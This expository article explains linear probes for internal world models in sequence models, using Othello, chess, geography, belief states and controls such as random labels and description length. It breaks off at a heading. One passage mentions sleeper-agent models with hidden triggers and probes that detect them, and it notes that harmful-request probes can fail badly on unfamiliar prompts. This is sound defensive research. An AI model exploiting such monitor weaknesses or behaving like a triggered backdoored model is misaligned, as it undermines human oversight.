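# Training Robust Linear Probes for World Models Inside Sequence Models

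## What are linear probes and internal world models?

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression fit to the activations of an already trained neural network. Researchers use it to read a fact out of those activations, such as the part of speech of a word, the latitude of a city or the contents of a square on a game board. Probes are among the most common tools for studying sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game.

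Much of the interest in probes comes from a dispute about what sequence models learn from prediction. A sequence model receives only the sequence, never the thing the sequence describes. One view is that it learns only a large number of surface correlations. Another is that training gives it a world model, an internal description of the process behind the sequence. If a network has such a description, a simple function of its activations should recover it, and a probe tests whether one can. Researchers often use board games for these tests because they know the true state of the board at every move. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) probed a model of the game Othello in this way, and many other studies have followed.

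The term "world model" has no agreed meaning. In reinforcement learning, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), it usually means a learned model of how the environment changes, together with a predictor of rewards, and other researchers apply it to video generators. Probing researchers use it in a weaker sense, for an internal representation from which a simple function can read the current state of the world.

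### From moves to activations

As an example, consider a toy game that Black and White play on a strip of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. Black places a disc on an empty square, then White does, then Black again. Each new disc changes the colour of any disc on a neighbouring square. The player with more discs of their colour at the end wins. A transcript lists the three squares played and the winner, for instance 3 5 1 B. There are sixty possible games.

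A sequence model of this game has a vocabulary of seven tokens, one for each of the five squares and two letters, and it trains by predicting each next token in a set of transcripts. The transcripts don't state that the squares form a strip or that discs have colours. Likewise, the Othello model had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 lies below B4.

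Most current sequence models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, which also carries information about the token's place in the sequence. The vector had 512 numbers in the Othello model; it has 4,096 in the language model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (8 and 32 in these two models), and each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is a small network with a nonlinear step in it, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to the vector that was already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, who leave out a rescaling step for simplicity, layer ℓ computes:

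h′ = hℓ₋₁ + Attention(hℓ₋₁)

hℓ = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more linear map turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A probe's input activation is usually the residual stream at one layer and one position. In the toy game, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so after the moves 3 5 1, only the vector at the third position can reflect all three moves. A probe for the final board would therefore use that vector.

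*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Layers can write different information into different subspaces, meaning different sets of directions within the vector, and that information stays there unless a later layer removes it. Although everything in the stream is a sum, each later layer responds to that sum nonlinearly, as the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out. The additive structure therefore doesn't guarantee that linear tools suit transformers, and the case for linear methods has to rest on how well they work.

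### Fitting the probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the probe its name while studying image classifiers, and compared it to a thermometer: it takes a reading and leaves the network alone. To probe the toy model for square 3, a researcher runs the frozen model on many games, saves the activation h after the third move of each, and labels it with the true contents of the square: empty, black or white. The probe's prediction is

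p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights per label and b one constant per label. Each row of W is a direction in activation space, and the label whose direction matches h best, after adding its constant, gets the highest probability. Fitting means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(correct label) over the training examples. The problem is convex, so there are no poor local minima for the fit to get stuck in. The researcher then measures accuracy on held-out games, which played no part in the fitting. To read a whole board, one fits a set of labels for each square; for Othello that makes a map from 512 numbers to 64 squares with three scores each, as in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023).

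Some targets are quantities. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of place names through the Llama-2 language models and fitted a linear regression from the activations to latitude and longitude. They used ridge regression, which picks the W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A stacks the activations, Y stacks the true coordinates, and the second term penalises large weights. The usual score is R², which equals 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations of the true values from their mean. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than always guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For the largest Llama-2 model, R² was 0.911 for places around the world and 0.359 for places in New York City. Such scores need a baseline, because *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates that the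 spelling of the names alone accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw score for world and US places.

For yes-or-no targets, many papers report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the ordering of the scores, so computing it requires no cut-off between "yes" and "no". However, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a cut-off chosen on one dataset will suit another.

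A probe's results depend on several choices the experimenter makes, including which layer to probe. Gurnee and Tegmark found that their scores rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off. Token position also matters. They mostly used the last token of a name, but for news headlines, a full stop added at the end gave better results than the headline's own last token. The choice of labels can matter even more. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, made linear probes work on the Othello model by labelling discs "mine" and "yours" where earlier work had used black and white. The experimenter also chooses the regularisation strength λ, which sets the penalty on large weights. This choice has to use only the training data so that the held-out score still measures performance on unseen data.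 *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a re-examination of the geography result, selects λ by cross-validation inside the training set, from twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000.

A stronger probe would usually score higher than a linear one, but it might do so by computing the answer itself. The three moves of a toy game already determine the colour of every disc, so a probe that was itself a small neural network could, given enough games, learn to work out the colours from the list of moves alone. A high score would then be evidence about the probe rather than the model. Alain and Bengio make the underlying point with information theory: no layer can add information about the input that the layer before it lacked. Layers can change the form of that information, and a linear probe tests whether a linear function can already extract it.

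Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports an opposing argument from Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. That seems right when the goal is to measure the amount of information, but research on world models mostly has a different goal. Even a linear probe can have plenty of room to memorise. Those in the geography study had between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for each coordinate.

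### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this practice into a definition. They start with a world W, which for the toy game is an actual match between two people at a table. An observation function α turns the world into input data X; here, somebody writes down the moves. The first part of the network, f₁, maps X to activations Z, and the rest, f₂, maps Z to an output Y. The world model M is a simplified version of the world, in this case the colours on the five squares, which a modelling function φ extracts from the match by looking at the strip. The activations contain the world model if there is a simple function g from Z to M such that

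g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for each state w of the world. In words, writing down the moves, running the network and applying g gives the same board as looking at the strip. With g restricted to linear functions, g is a linear probe. Without some restriction the definition would be empty, since for almost any network one could build a g elaborate enough to make it true. In practice the equation holds only approximately, and the authors treat a loose fit as evidence for a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour.

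The definition covers the state of the world but not how actions change it. It also concerns the network's internals, not its performance. A table listing all sixty transcripts would predict every winner, but few people would call it a model of the game. Linearity alone doesn't fully rule out such tables. If a network gave each transcript its own direction in activation space, W could store the right board for each one and the equation would hold. Testing on held-out games reveals this memorization, because the probe has no useful weights for transcripts it wasn't trained on.

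Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions to exclude trivial cases, and four toy games show how they work.

| Moves | Final board | Square 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 5 1 | black on 1 and 3, white on 5 | black | Black |
| 3 2 4 | black on 3 and 4, white on 2 | black | Black |
| 3 2 1 | black on 1 and 2, white on 3 | white | Black |
| 3 5 4 | black on 4 and 5, white on 3 | white | Black |

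A world model is "learned" if no function as simple as the probe could have read it straight from the input. A linear function of the transcript gives each move at each turn a fixed number of points and adds them up. The top two games contain, between them, the same moves at the same turns as the bottom two, so the two pairs have the same total. No cut-off can then put both games with a black disc on square 3 above it and both games with a white one below. If a linear probe on the activations does separate them, the network has computed something that a linear function of the transcript cannot. This argument would fail without the colour-changing rule, since each disc would keep the colour of whoever played it, and the turn number would reveal that colour. In Othello, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues considered only probes that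 also had to get the colour right. Geography is a harder case because statistics of which words occur near which already contain a rough linear map of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think more work would be needed to call the maps in language models learned.

"Emergent" means that no simple function of the output Y should give M either. All four games above end in a win for Black, but square 3 is black in two of them and white in the other two, so the correct forecast is not enough to determine the board. If the network had been trained to output the final board, we would expect to find the board inside it.

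The "causal" condition requires the output, or some simplified aspect of it, to be a function of M. Researchers test this with interventions, which change the activations during a run. After 3 5 1, Black leads by two discs to one. If researchers edit the activation so that the probe reads white on square 3, a network that relies on the board should switch its forecast to W. After 3 2 1, turning square 3 from white to black should not change the forecast, because Black wins either way. When M determines the entire output, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call it causally complete. They think this may be attainable for synthetic tasks but is unlikely for something like ChatGPT.

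### Decodability, robustness and causal use

People who report a successful probe may be claiming that the state can be decoded from the activations, that the probe still works when the data change, or that the model uses the information the probe decodes. An ordinary held-out score supports only the first claim, and only for data like the training data.

A probe can fail to be robust even in the toy game. Suppose that in every training game Black opens on 3 and White replies on 2. Square 3 then ends up black exactly when Black finishes on 4, so a probe that only detects a final move to 4 gets every held-out game of this kind right. If White replies on 5 instead, the same probe is wrong about both 3 5 1 and 3 5 4. Similarly, Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a network trained on text about places might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn a latitude for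 each country. They tested this by leaving whole countries out of the training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, with chance at 0.5. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, which is clearly worse but still far better than chance. Probes for harmful requests have done much worse. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that one for the language model Gemma-3-4b-it dropped from 99.6% on familiar data to 29.5% on another set of harmful prompts.

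Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a short argument that a network can contain a world model without causally using it. Suppose the activation space consists of two parts, Z₁ and Z₂, where Z₁ contains the world model and the rest of the network takes its input only from Z₂. In the toy game, Z₁ might hold the five colours while Z₂ holds a memorised list of which transcripts end in B. A linear probe on the whole activation would recover the board in all sixty games, but overwriting Z₁ with any other board wouldn't change the forecast. So even a very robust probe doesn't establish that the network uses the world model.

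This could easily happen in a real transformer, since information in the residual stream persists by default and may be left over from earlier processing. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that linear maps on high-dimensional activations are powerful enough that one of them could pick out a simple aspect of the world that the network never uses. The probing procedure doesn't prevent this because, as Belinkov notes, the probe is trained separately from the model, and the model's own task plays no part in fitting the probe. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, either, because it may be there in a form that the probe cannot read.

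How much of this matters depends on what the probe is for. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. It detected the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. Such a probe can work as an alarm whether or not the model depends on the direction the probe measures, provided its AUROC stays high on the inputs it is used on.

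## What world states have linear probes recovered?

Researchers have probed the board in a game of Othello more thoroughly than any other world state. The first linear probes for it mostly failed, but later ones succeeded on the same network because researchers labeled the squares differently. Linear probes have since recovered chess positions, the strength of chess players, the coordinates of real places, the dates of real events, and an ideal observer's uncertainty about a hidden process.

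### The Othello board

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs, two of each colour, fill the centre squares at the start, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. A disc can flip many times, often because of a move on the far side of the board, so working out each disc's colour from a list of moves takes some work.

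Li and colleagues trained one model on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. On unseen games, the synthetic-data model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they removed every game that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained again. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

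They then fitted probes that labelled each square black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares for the synthetic-data model and 23.6% for the championship model. These results are poor, and show that the linear probes had learned very little about colour. Always guessing "empty" is wrong on about 47% of squares, so a probe that identified every occupied square but guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong on about 23.5%.

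Probes with one hidden layer did far better, with errors as low as 1.7% for the synthetic-data model and 9.4% for the championship model. Their error on an untrained network never fell below 25.4%, so the probe's extra power alone couldn't explain the improvement. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

### Why "mine" and "yours" work better

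*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* probed the same synthetic-data model with different labels. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent, so black discs are "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. With these labels, linear probe accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer to 99.6% at the best one. With black, white and empty as the labels, linear probes reached at most 75.0%, and even nonlinear probes reached at most 98.7%.

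The new labels suit the task because the model predicts moves for both players. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would stay the same. To predict a legal move, the network therefore needs to distinguish the mover's discs from the opponent's, but not black discs from white ones.

The black/white and "mine"/"yours" labels for a square can change independently, as D5 shows. It holds a white disc at the start. If Black opens on C5, the disc flips to black and is "yours" because White moves next. If White replies on C6, the disc flips back to white but is still "yours" because Black moves next. If White replies on C4 instead, the disc stays black and changes from "yours" to "mine". If Black opens on E3 rather than C5, the disc stays white and is "mine" because White moves next.

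| Moves so far | Next to move | Colour of D5 | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | black | yours |
| C5 C4 | Black | black | mine |
| C5 C6 | Black | white | yours |
| E3 | White | white | mine |

Let o be 1 when D5 is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, every row of the table satisfies

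c = o × t

Suppose the activations have one direction for o and another for t. A linear probe's score for "black" over "white" is then a weighted sum, ao + bt + k, which must be positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. In the first two rows, (o, t) is (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the two scores add up to 2k. In the last two, it is (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the scores again add up to 2k. No choice of weights works, because 2k would have to be both positive and negative. A linear probe can therefore return the colour only if the network has already multiplied o by t and stored the result.

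A hidden layer can do the multiplication. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, needs only two hidden units per square:

c = ReLU(o + t) + ReLU(−o − t) − 1

The nonlinear probes may have learned something like this, which would explain how they could recover colours from a network that represents ownership. A linear probe fitted only to Black's turns would also recover colours on those turns, since "mine" always means black there, but it would swap the two colours on White's turns.

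Other evidence fits this account. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's. They also trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. The probes' F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 97.1%.

The original linear score correctly measured how well a linear function could read black and white, but it gave little evidence about whether a linear function could read the board in some other form. Relabelling also carries a risk, since a researcher could build so much of the answer into the labels that the probe has little left to decode. I don't think that happened here, because converting between the two label sets requires knowing only whose turn it is, which can nearly always be worked out by counting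 moves.

### Retests of the Othello result

Later work has found the same effect of the labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports probe accuracies of 74.9% to 75.8% with the old labels and 90.8% to 99.5% with the new ones, across the layers of a separately trained model. Linear probes with the new labels also worked on a single-layer model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a 2026 retest of the original model, linear probes scored 74.5% with the old labels and 98.6% with the new ones. Disc placement without any flips was enough to explain the lower figure. The retest also shows that counting moves is not quite enough to tell whose turn it is, because a pass shifts the odd-even pattern and nothing in the input marks it. The model's predictions were legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall.

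In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied variants of Othello, including one in which a move deletes the trapped discs instead of flipping them. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked on every variant they tried. They also trained a single model on a mixture of ordinary Othello and the deletion game, and gave it move sequences that were legal in both. After about twelve moves, such a sequence almost never comes from the deletion game. At layer 5, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate on these sequences, while a probe for the deletion board was about 67% accurate. The second probe had been very accurate on typical deletion games, so the network seems to mostly represent the board for the more likely game.

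A full set of linear probes has 192 directions, three for each of 64 squares, and nothing in the fitting procedure relates one square to another. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions share parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each label, and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix B. The score for label c on square s is

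rₛᵀ B f꜀

This matched the 99% accuracy of ordinary linear probes with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. The label vectors needed only two dimensions, one separating empty squares from occupied ones and the other separating the two players. The 192 directions are therefore much less independent than they appear with separate probes.

Linear probes can also recover which moves are legal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) fitted them to separate legal moves from illegal ones, and to distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. The probes separated all of these well, though they separated legal moves from moves onto occupied squares least well.

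In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) went beyond the original architecture by training seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full synthetic dataset, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. They worried that a probe might succeed through spurious correlations and that it reveals little about how a network arranges information overall, so they compared the models with each other.

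Yuan and Søgaard's unsupervised test learns a linear map from one model's activations to another's without the board labels a probe needs. Initially, it has no information about which activations come from the same game. A discriminator network is trained to classify which model a vector came from, while the map is trained to make that classification difficult. The procedure then pairs the closest vectors and refines the map on those pairs. The score is the average cosine similarity between the aligned activations, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

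The abstract mentions up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", but the reported similarities range from 72.6% to 97.2%. These similarities are evidence that different models organise games in similar ways, but I find them weaker evidence about the board than a probe's score. Two models could align because both represent the move number or the latest move. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games each. With that little synthetic data, 27% to 38% of their top predictions were illegal, so they can't have been tracking the board very reliably.

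### Chess positions and player skill

The clearest Othello results come from models trained on random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the methods that worked well on those models gave poor results on the model trained on championship games. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues also found that the championship model can predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. One possible reason is the small number of human Othello games, so Karvonen turned to chess, which has far more.

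He trained models with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in 16 million games from the website Lichess, written in ordinary chess notation. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games it played, each had diverged from every training game by the tenth turn, so it wasn't just replaying games it had seen.

Karvonen's chess probes assign each square one of 13 labels: blank, or one of six kinds of piece for each player. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000.

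| Network | Squares correct | Skill group correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Probes on random networks score high on squares partly because at least half the squares on a chess board are always blank. The trained network's lead of almost 25 points is therefore much better evidence than its 99.6% score alone that training produced a linear representation of the board.

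Karvonen used the "mine" and "yours" labels and fitted one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so black and white labels would have given identical scores. His results show that linear probes can read the chess position on each player's turns, but they can't show whether the network uses the relative coding found in Othello.

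The moves in a chess game determine the board position exactly, but they only give evidence of a player's skill. Estimating skill can help a model trained on human games predict moves, since strong and weak players choose different ones. Karvonen first used probes to predict White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so guessing near the middle would give a fairly small error. He then used probes to distinguish players below 1550 from players above 2050, which produced the scores in the table. Leaving out everyone in between makes the task easier, so the 90.5% score doesn't mean that the model can place a typical player accurately, though it is still a large improvement over the random networks.

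Probes for the board state were most accurate at layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 12 of the larger one, while probes for player skill were most accurate at the final layer. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the position and possible moves while it estimates skill, and that the skill estimate then influences which move it selects.

### Places and dates in language models

In board games, the network has to work out the state from the moves in its input, but a city's name doesn't record where the city is, so a language model that can locate it must have learned the location from its training text. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this kind of knowledge with six datasets, each with about 20,000 to 40,000 entries. Three contained places. The others contained historical figures, with years of death spanning 3,000 years; songs, films and books, with release dates; and *New York Times*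 headlines, with publication dates.

The paper compared ridge regression with a nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units. The scores below are R² on held-out names for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

| Target | Linear, 7 billion parameters | Linear, 70 billion | Nonlinear, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
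| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Across all three model sizes tested, the nonlinear probe never improved R² by more than 0.02 over the linear probe, and it often did worse. A linear map can therefore read nearly everything about coordinates and dates that this nonlinear probe can. In the original Othello comparison, by contrast, adding a hidden layer removed most of the error. The larger models also did better on every dataset.

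Asking the model for the location or date before giving the name made little difference to the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name or writing the name in capitals lowered them noticeably. The model apparently retrieves the information even without being asked, but irrelevant text can interfere.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Even an ideal observer of a sequence is sometimes unsure of the state behind it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network represents that uncertainty. They generated data from hidden Markov models, which move randomly between hidden states and emit a token with each move. A belief state describes the observer's uncertainty by assigning a probability to each hidden state, given the tokens so far.

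One example process repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. Its three hidden states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random bit". An observer who doesn't know where in the pattern the sequence began gives each state a probability of 1/3. The first token is therefore the fixed 0 with probability 1/3, and a random bit that happens to be 0 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the observer sees a 0, dividing each of these by their total of 1/2 gives a 2/3 chance that the process will emit the fixed 1 next and a 1/3 chance that it will emit the fixed 0.

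In general, let η be a row of probabilities for the hidden states, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table giving, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting token x and moving from the first to the second. The updated belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x.

Two beliefs can imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later tokens. After 01, the observer knows that a random bit comes next. After 10, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next token is 0 or 1 with probability one half each. But the token after that is certain to be 0 after 01, and has only a one-quarter chance of being 0 after 10. A network that stored only its next-token prediction could not distinguish these two beliefs.

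To test for belief states, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on tokens emitted by processes with hidden states. They calculated the correct probabilities of the hidden states after each input, then fitted a linear regression from the activations to those probabilities. Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about them form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression recovered that fractal from the 64 numbers in the final layer's activations, even when they fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the recovered points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal didn't come from the regression alone.

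Their second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The regression recovered these states from the activations of all the layers together but not from the final layer alone, which makes sense because by then the network can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token. The distances between the recovered points matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions, so the network had kept information about the future beyond the next token.

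These processes have only a handful of hidden states, and the researchers knew all the probabilities, so they could calculate the right label for every input, which nobody can do for ordinary text. Later studies examined how transformers compute beliefs in such small settings. As Cao and colleagues summarise one result, attention adds up small corrections from each earlier token to reach the current belief.

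Chawla and colleagues found something similar in a model they trained on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant that flips only the outermost two trapped discs. Many openings are legal in both games, so the moves don't always determine which one is being played. The researchers calculated the correct probability of each game from the moves and fitted linear probes to predict it. In layers 1 to 4, the probes did no better than a baseline that received only the moves and their turn numbers. From layer 5 onwards, the probes' estimates were typically within about 0.1 of the correct probability.

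## How much of a probe's score reflects what the model computed?

A probe can score well even if the model hasn't computed the property being probed. The answer may already be easy to read from the input, or the probe may learn the task from its own training examples. Researchers have several controls for these possibilities, and a probe can pass one and fail another.

### Untrained networks

The simplest control is to fit the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights, where training can't be responsible for the probe's score. Li and colleagues did this for Othello, with each square labelled black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong on 26.7% to 28.9% of squares in the untrained network, depending on the layer. Training the network lowered that error by only 5 to 7 points, compared with up to 24 points for probes with a hidden layer.

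Random weights scramble the input but rarely destroy it, so a probe can often recover much of it from an untrained network. The effect is stronger in language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to predict a word's part of speech from ELMo, a recurrent network that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. The probes were right 97.2% of the time on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. When ELMo's word embeddings were run through an untrained recurrent network instead, a probe still scored 96.3%, so by accuracy alone ELMo's second layer was hardly better than random processing.

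Comparing a trained network's probe score with an untrained copy's is fair only if the probe suits both. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, used ridge regression to predict the positions of objects in a picture from the activations of the vision model DINOv3. With a fixed penalty on large weights, R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the trained model's score rose only to 0.91, but the untrained copy's doubled to 0.66. The untrained activations varied much less, so the probe needed larger weights, which the fixed penalty discouraged. A poorly chosen penalty can therefore make training seem to contribute far more to the score than it does.

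### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They assigned each word a random part of speech and used it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. No grammatical rule predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

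| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so the probe used nearly all of its extra capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it didn't reliably help.

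The linear probe scored almost the same on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on the untrained network (96.3%), but its selectivity differed more. Selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes partly guess a word's part of speech from which word it is, and that the word is harder to identify from the second layer. If so, the second layer's score reflects what ELMo learned about context more than the untrained network's score does.

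High selectivity may indicate that a representation genuinely encodes a property, as Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 review, but it doesn't show which part of the network produced that encoding. The untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6 even though its random weights had learned no grammar. Its inputs were trained word embeddings, which already group words in ways that help with real parts of speech but not with random ones.

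*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) argues that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so context doesn't matter. The best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words.

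Accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when the researchers switched to a random model. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, however, it rose from 71.2% on ELMo's first layer to 75.7% on the untrained network. A low control score may therefore mean only that the activations make words hard to identify.

This control would need redesigning for board games. If each of Othello's 60 possible moves had a random label, a linear probe with 512 inputs could probably memorise all of them, provided the latest move was easy to decode from the activations. Selectivity would then be low, but that would be little evidence of how the same probe decodes the board state.

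### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a label the probe predicts with near certainty takes almost no bits.

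Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, however. In the "online" version of the method, Alice sends the first block of labels without any help, and both of them train a probe on it. They use this probe to encode the second block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end of the data. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

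where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

For example, encoding 1,000 labels of two equally common kinds takes 1,000 bits without a probe. Suppose a probe gives both kinds equal probability for the first 100 examples, then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. The first 100 labels take 100 bits and the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. For a second probe that needs 500 examples to become that good, the total is about 576 bits. The first probe learned a simpler pattern, although both end up equally accurate.

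Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo's word embeddings, using a probe with two hidden layers. The probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. They repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the random labels never took fewer bits. Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another experiment, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a randomly initialised one, while the labels took 192 kilobits with ELMo's layer and 294 with the random one.

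Voita and Titov also tried a "variational" code, whose length directly includes the information in the probe's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that Blier and Ollivier had found variational codes to be often much longer than online ones. Voita and Titov's two codes gave similar results, and the online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe.

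*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) developed a closely related Bayesian score. It averages the probability of the labels over all probes in a family, which penalises families flexible enough to fit almost anything. Across 28 language tasks, random representations never beat trained ones. The random representations were either pure noise or a fixed random vector for each word, so this was an easier test than a comparison with an untrained network. The paper also found that linear probes can overfit. With too little regularisation, a linear probe for German parts of speech did much better on its training data than on new data.

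A short description shows that the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, but the pattern may have been just as simple in the input. For instance, the labels for whether an Othello square is occupied should have a short description in almost any network that records the moves.

### Conditional probing

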